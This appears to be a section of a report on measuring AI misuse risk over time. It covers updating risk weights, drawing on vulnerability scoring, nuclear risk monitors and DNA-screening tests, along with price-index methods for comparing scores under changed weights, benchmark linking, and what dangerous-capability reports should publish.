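Computer security uses both fixed and frequently updated scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, provides CVSS base scores, which describe a flaw's innate characteristics, but doesn't assess the parts of CVSS that change with outside events.

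The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that EPSS scores change daily in response to new exploit code, shifts in attacks, or revised information about a flaw. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* lists hourly updates for paying customers.

Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, compared a common rule, "fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more", with an EPSS rule that covers about the same share of exploited flaws:

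| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixes that address an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS with similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

Jacobs helps develop EPSS, and the comparison uses attack data collected for EPSS, so an outside test is useful. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, used each system's scores from 30 days after publication to select 5% of flaws. They then counted how many of these were added to the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities within the next 180 days.

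| Flaws published | Flaws that later joined the list | EPSS caught | CVSS caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

EPSS clearly did better in the first period. CVSS gives many flaws the same score, so the result depends partly on how the researchers break ties, but CVSS could not have caught more than 9 however they broke them. In the second period, there were only 589 places for 1,434 flaws with a CVSS score of 9.8. CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5, so that result doesn't show which system is better. Even in the first period, both systems missed 21 of the 40 flaws.

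Neither comparison shows how much daily updates help. EPSS predicts exploitation and CVSS measures severity, so EPSS might do better even if nobody updated it. To isolate the benefit of updating, researchers would need to compare current EPSS scores with those from a month or a year earlier.

In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, one flaw's EPSS score rose from 0.035 to 0.638 in about three weeks, and the flaw was later added to the government list. It was already in the top 5% at 0.035, so its high ranking didn't depend on the update. Meanwhile, its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8, which removed it from the CVSS selection. The drop was a correction rather than a change in the flaw's severity, because the study's rules gave priority to the National Vulnerability Database's own assessment once it was available.

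EPSS has also changed through corrections. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) found sudden but usually small changes in its scores on the days in 2022 and 2023 when a new version of EPSS replaced the old one. An analyst using EPSS to track drift would need to remove these jumps.

The latest version of EPSS is more accurate than the one in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure where random guesses score about 0.025 and perfect predictions score 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports 0.779 for version 3, but version 4 added new kinds of attack data, so the lower scores since then don't mean that EPSS has become worse.

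EPSS can be updated often because it has plenty of outcomes to learn from. Every month, its developers see evidence that attackers are exploiting around 12,000 flaws, partly from private data that security companies share with them. Each prediction covers only 30 days, so the developers soon find out whether it was right. Updating is also mostly automated, so each new update takes little extra work.

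EPSS still supplies only part of what a risk weight needs. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS doesn't account for a particular organisation's defences or estimate the damage an exploit would do. EPSS also scores individual flaws, while a risk weight concerns a skill that attackers may use on thousands of them. An analyst could use EPSS to help estimate attack activity, but would need other evidence on how much harm AI adds.

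### Risk monitors in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants update their risk estimates often, even though serious accidents are very rare. The IAEA's *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999) describes a risk model that engineers revise as the plant, or their understanding of it, changes. A risk monitor uses that model to calculate the plant's current risk, given which equipment is working. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005) report that the first monitors began operating in 1988 and that more than 110 were in use by the end of 2003.

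Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, needs only one, and each fails independently 1% of the time. Both then fail together 0.01% of the time. If engineers take one pump out for repairs, the chance of having no working pump rises to 1%, a hundredfold increase. The risk weight of the other pump's reliability also rises a hundredfold, because that pump no longer has a backup. The plant's risk monitor can calculate this at once, without a new estimate of the 1%.

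The IAEA distinguishes this kind of adjustment from a revision of the model. Engineers may reconfigure a monitor daily to show which equipment is out of service, but they revise its structure and failure rates only when they revise the underlying safety assessment.

Analysts could treat AI risk weights in the same way, revising the expert estimates occasionally but updating the measurable inputs whenever new data arrive. In the patching model, for example, the weight given to building exploits from patches depends on the median time that owners take to install a patch. A new median would change the weight immediately, without the need to interview experts again.

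This depends on a detailed and well-documented model. The IAEA wants engineers to be able to trace every part of a living assessment to information about the plant or to a stated assumption. It also warns that a simplification can distort the weights while leaving the total risk correct. Some models of plants with three steam generators assign every tube rupture to one of them. That generator then appears three times as likely to rupture as it is, and the other two appear never to rupture. An AI risk model that assigned every break-in to stolen passwords could distort capability weights in a similar way.

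The comparison is limited because attackers, unlike pumps, can respond to the state of the defences. They may wait for one to fail or switch to another route. A monitor for AI risk would therefore need to check regularly whether attackers had changed their behaviour, as well as which defences were working.

### What biologists could measure

Biology has no equivalent of the attack data behind EPSS. The highest of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts given earlier was a 1.25% yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic, and even at that rate the average wait for the first one would be 80 years. Such epidemics are too rare to check a monthly forecast against, and waiting for more of them would defeat the purpose of the forecast.

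A risk monitor for biology is more realistic, because analysts can measure some defences even though attacks are rare. They could track how many DNA suppliers screen their orders, which suppliers have installed the latest software patches, and how often screening catches test orders. If NIST sent 100 realistic test orders and suppliers caught 90, the true detection rate would probably be within about six percentage points of 90%. That would be precise enough to detect a serious decline, although the result would apply only to the suppliers and types of sequence tested.

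These measurements would directly update the estimated chance of getting a dangerous order past screening. Analysts would still need expert judgement to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack and how often someone with the right DNA would fail in the laboratory. Repeating those estimates every month would add little unless the experts had learned something new.

An analyst could update the screening inputs after each round of tests and consult the experts again once a year or after an important laboratory result. NSTM-6 takes full effect in October 2027, which would be another reason to run new tests, but the rule alone wouldn't justify lowering a weight before those tests showed that suppliers had improved.

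## Comparing scores when the weights have changed

When an analyst updates the weights, scores from different years are no longer comparable. If this year's best model scores lower than last year's, readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the model is less capable or the weights have changed.

### A flat line that hides progress

The invented attack with skills X, Y and Z shows how misleading it can be to compare scores when the weights have changed. Its relative weights, rounded to add up to one, were 0.38, 0.37 and 0.25 before the company defended its database, and 0.21, 0.07 and 0.72 afterwards. Suppose model A comes out before the defence and model B a year later, when the defence is in place. A model's total score is the sum of its scores on each skill, each multiplied by that skill's weight.

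| | X | Y | Z | Total with old weights | Total with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.574 | 0.326 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.570 |

An analyst who switched weights without saying so would publish 0.574 in the first year and 0.570 in the second. The scores would look almost unchanged, although B is better than A at every skill.

To separate the two causes, the analyst can change one thing at a time. Moving from A to B under the old weights adds 0.150, and then switching to the new weights subtracts 0.154. In the other order, the new weights subtract 0.248 and the better model adds 0.244. Neither order is more correct, so it is reasonable to average them:

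change in score = +0.197 from capability − 0.201 from weights = −0.004

With only two causes, this average is the same as the Shapley values in SaferAI's cyber report.

Part of the −0.201 could be correction rather than drift. Suppose new evidence shows that the first year's weights should have been 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Model A's first score should then have been 0.520, so correction accounts for −0.054. Repeating the calculation from 0.520 gives +0.207 from capability and −0.157 from drift. The three parts still add up to −0.004.

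### Index formulas

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because people change what they buy while prices are changing. *Consumer Price Index Theory* (Diewert, 2023), a draft introduction to the theory volume of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), sets out the standard solutions. They also apply to AI if scores replace prices and risk weights replace the quantities people buy.

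Let s be a model's score on a skill and w the skill's weight, with subscript 0 for the first year and 1 for the second. Σ means the sum over all skills.

base-weight (Laspeyres) index = Σ w₀s₁ / Σ w₀s₀

current-weight (Paasche) index = Σ w₁s₁ / Σ w₁s₀

Each formula uses the same weights in the numerator and denominator, so only differences in scores affect the result. From A to B, the Laspeyres index is 0.724 / 0.574 = 1.26, a rise of 26%. The Paasche index is 0.570 / 0.326 = 1.75, a rise of 75%. The Paasche index is much higher because B improved most at Z, which the defence had made more important.

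Diewert discusses a close parallel, in which consumers' tastes change between two years. Measuring inflation with the old tastes or the new ones is equally valid, and someone who needs a single figure can take the geometric mean. The Fisher index does this with the two formulas above:

Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

For A and B it gives 1.49, a rise of 49%. That is a fair summary of the past year, but the new weights matter more for decisions today, because attackers now face the new defences.

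Old weights are still useful for measuring a trend. Anterola and colleagues similarly measure the speed of AI progress by comparing each company's latest progress with its trend over a fixed past period, because a rising baseline could hide a steady acceleration. They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was 2.7 times as fast as its earlier trend. If the baseline had doubled, the same progress would have looked only 1.3 times as fast.

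A third method links many short comparisons together:

chain index = (year 0 to 1) × (year 1 to 2) × … × (last year to this year)

Each link in a chained index can use weights from the two years it compares. This helps when a new defence adds a skill to the list, such as the ability to switch that defence off. An index with a fixed base year has no weight for that skill, but a chained index can add one at the next link if someone tests both the older and the newer model on the skill. Developers therefore need to keep old models available to testers.

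### The precedent of the US consumer price index

The US consumer price index (CPI) combines these methods. It tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods between updates, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) links each new basket to the last. BLS updated the spending weights about every 10 to 15 years in the index's first half-century, and every two years from 2002.

In January 2023 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began updating the weights in its Consumer Price Index (CPI) every year. BLS's *2023 CPI Weight Information* gives the pandemic's sudden effect on spending as one reason. Petrol fell from 3.37% of spending in 2019 to 2.57% in 2020, but weights based on both years combined put it at 2.98%. The change also cut the average age of the spending data from 36 months to 24. BLS had calculated that yearly updates would have lowered measured inflation by only 0.031 percentage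 points a year between 2002 and 2020.

BLS then published the index with both the old and the new weights for three months of 2023. In January the two versions of the overall index were 299.15 and 299.17. Some parts differed more. For example, the price of piped gas rose 7.7% that month with the old weights and 6.6% with the new ones.

AI risk weights could change much faster than household spending does. In the invented example, a single defence lowered model B's total from 0.724 to 0.570. Publishing both versions therefore matters more for AI risk than it did for prices.

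### What relative weights leave out

Relative weights can't show that a defence has lowered the total risk. The unnormalised weights in the example were 0.46, 0.45 and 0.30 before the defence and 0.136, 0.045 and 0.48 after it. Their sum fell from 1.21 to 0.661.

| | Relative weights | Unnormalised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, old defences | 0.574 | 0.696 |
| Model B, new defences | 0.570 | 0.376 |
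| Change | −0.004 | −0.320 |
| From capability | +0.197 | +0.172 |
| From weights | −0.201 | −0.492 |

The flat line therefore shows neither the improvement in every skill nor the 46% fall in the unnormalised score. An official who saw only the relative version might think the defence had achieved nothing.

BLS has a precedent for this too. Alongside percentage weights, it publishes "cost weights", which are estimated spending totals in dollars that users can add together.

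The unnormalised score adds up only marginal effects and leaves out harm from attackers who don't use the model, so it is still not an estimate of total risk. A report should give total expected harm as a separate figure.

### Chain drift

A chain index can drift from the true value even if every link is correct. One way to check for this is to see what the index does when the scores and weights return to their starting values. Suppose that in the third year the developer withdraws model B, leaving A as the best model available, and the company's defence fails. The scores and weights are now the same as in the first year, so the index should be back at 1.

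| Formula for each link | Year 1 to 2 | Year 2 to 3 | Chain index in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Paasche | 1.75 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Fisher | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The Laspeyres chain ends 28% too low and the Paasche chain 39% too high. Each Laspeyres link uses the weights from its start, so the rise in Z counts at a weight of 0.25 and the later fall at 0.72. If defenders had instead blocked the skill that AI had just improved at, the rise would have counted at a high weight and the fall at a low one, and the Laspeyres chain would have drifted upwards.

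The Fisher chain passes here because the example has only two different states. With three or more, it can also drift. Diewert reports that an earlier edition of the manual recommended chaining this kind of formula, but that statistical agencies often got implausibly low price levels when they tried it on detailed shop data. This happened mainly because people stock up during sales and then buy less than usual when the price goes back up.

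*"Chain drift" in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (Cage, Williams and Church, 2021) measured the problem in US price data from 1999 to 2017. A Laspeyres index chained every month drifted upwards by an average of 1% a year. The Törnqvist formula, which averages the spending shares of the two months in each link, drifted by about 0.05% a year on the same test. But the drift was much larger in some categories. The Törnqvist chain showed fresh fruit getting 24% cheaper over the 18 years, while a direct comparison of the first and last months showed it getting 37% more expensive.

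Risk weights may behave more like the index for fruit than like the overall index, because filters fail and get repaired, and attackers switch routes and switch back. Cage and colleagues found less drift when they updated the weights less often, which is another reason not to link scores every month. An analyst could re-estimate the weights whenever a defence changes but add a link to the chain only once a year.

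Another remedy is to link each new period to the earlier period it most resembles, even if that isn't the most recent one. Diewert's preferred version measures resemblance by comparing relative prices, and it always passes the return test. In the example, the analyst would link the third year directly to the first and get exactly 1.

### When the tests wear out

The examples so far assume that the test for each skill stays the same, but researchers replace tests as models improve. Murray and colleagues use a benchmark as a risk indicator only if the best models score well below the maximum, the research community accepts it, and its tasks are relevant to the risk. They used Cybench in December 2025. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93% on it, and Anterola and colleagues dropped it. Their main replacement is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The best models completed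 22 steps on average at that time.

When scores are near a test's maximum, progress looks smaller than it is. Model B already scores 0.9 on Y, so its successor's improvement at Y can add at most 0.037 to the total with the old weights. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, and that top models can become statistically indistinguishable even if real differences remain.

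Replacing the test creates the opposite problem. If model B scores 0.9 on the old test for Y and 0.4 on a harder one, its total with the old weights drops by 0.185, although neither the model nor the world has changed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls the result a "moving battery", because the set of tests that can still distinguish between models keeps changing.

The solution is to run some models on both tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this on a large scale, with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability C and a test's difficulty D:

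score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope a sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1, and the old test has 40 tasks and a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 of 40 | not tested | 1.39 |
| Second | 37 of 40 | 30% | 2.51 |
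| Third | not tested | 45% | 3.16 |

The second model's score on the old test implies a capability of 2.51. It scored 30% on the new test, so that test must have a difficulty of 3.36. The third model scored 45% on the new test, which implies a capability of 3.16. The analyst can now compare the first and third models, although they never took the same test.

The link is sensitive to small score changes when the old test is nearly saturated. If the second model had solved one more old task, the gap between the first and third models would have been about a quarter larger. One more task near the middle of the scale would have changed a model's estimated capability less than a quarter as much. Very low scores cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. The best time to link two tests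 is therefore while several models score in the middle range on both. Real tests also differ in slope, so a link needs at least two shared models, and preferably many more.

The risk weight has to change along with the test. At the second model's level, a gain of one percentage point on the new test corresponds to about a third of a point on the old one. Applying the old test's weight per point to new scores would therefore overstate the risk from an improvement about threefold. The analyst can convert the weight using the link between the two tests or ask experts to estimate it again for the new tasks.

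*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that successive general benchmarks have different aims and don't belong on "one timeless difficulty scale". Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't capture some differences. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence on the result, although the questions would be the same.

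These objections are stronger for a risk score than for a general index, because risk weights are meant to treat skills differently. An analyst should link tests within each skill, for example an old test of exploit writing to a new one, and then apply the risk weights. This requires more shared results for each skill, which may not exist in biology, where several tests are private to one company.

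Scores are also harder to compare between organisations that use different tests. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's capability index from a different set of benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Even the same test can give different results under different conditions. In the network attack test, models got up to 59% further with ten times the computing budget. GPT-4o, the oldest model in Anterola and colleagues' comparison, completed 1.7 steps with a tenth of the others' budget, so part of the later rise to 22 steps comes from the larger budget. Murray and colleagues avoid benchmarks that use another AI system to mark the answers, because if the marker changed, new scores could not be compared with earlier ones.

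### What a report should publish

A report on dangerous capabilities should include enough scores for readers to tell these causes apart. The table gives an example for models A and B, assuming that A has no safeguards and that B has a filter that blocks half of all misuse, whichever skill is involved.

| | Model A, year one | Model B, year two |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight score (year-one weights) | 0.574 | 0.724 |
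| Current-weight score (year-two weights) | 0.326 | 0.570 |
| Unnormalised score without safeguards | 0.696 | 0.376 |
| Unnormalised score with safeguards | 0.696 | 0.188 |
| Date of the weights used in the unnormalised scores | Year one | Year two |
| Outside defences assumed in those weights | None against Y | Nine in ten attempts at Y blocked |

The first row shows that the models have improved. The second compares them under today's defences. The third shows the effect of the company's defence, and the fourth adds the effect of the developer's filter, which relative weights alone would not show at all.

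The report should give the date of the evidence behind the weights, which may be much older than the report itself. It should list the defences in enough detail for someone to notice when the list is out of date. For example, "80% of DNA suppliers screen orders, and they catch 90% of test orders" is more useful than "DNA suppliers screen orders" because a reader can check the figures. The report should also name the version of each test and the computing budget.

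Early weights may need revision as evidence accumulates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes preliminary figures for its chained CPI and replaces them with final ones a year later. A risk report could likewise label its newest weights provisional, and keep earlier versions available so that readers can distinguish corrections from changes over time.

The objection to reporting several figures is that most people want only one. Officials and journalists may ignore a table with six rows, and a choice of figures lets people pick the one that suits them. Model B's developer could correctly advertise a 46% fall in the unnormalised score, while a critic could, also correctly, quote a 75% rise in the Paasche index.

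One compromise is to publish a headline figure with many supporting tables, as the CPI does. For AI models, the best headline is probably the current-weight score without safeguards, with older models rescored under the same weights. This score compares what the models can do under today's defences and doesn't depend on developers' claims about their own filters. The publisher should choose the headline before seeing the results, so that nobody can switch to a more convenient one later.

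A single score is most reliable for comparing two models when one is at least as good as the other at every skill. Model B beats model A on skills X, Y and Z, so it scores higher under any set of weights with no negative values. If each model were better at some skill, the ranking could depend on the weights, and the report should note this next to the overall score.
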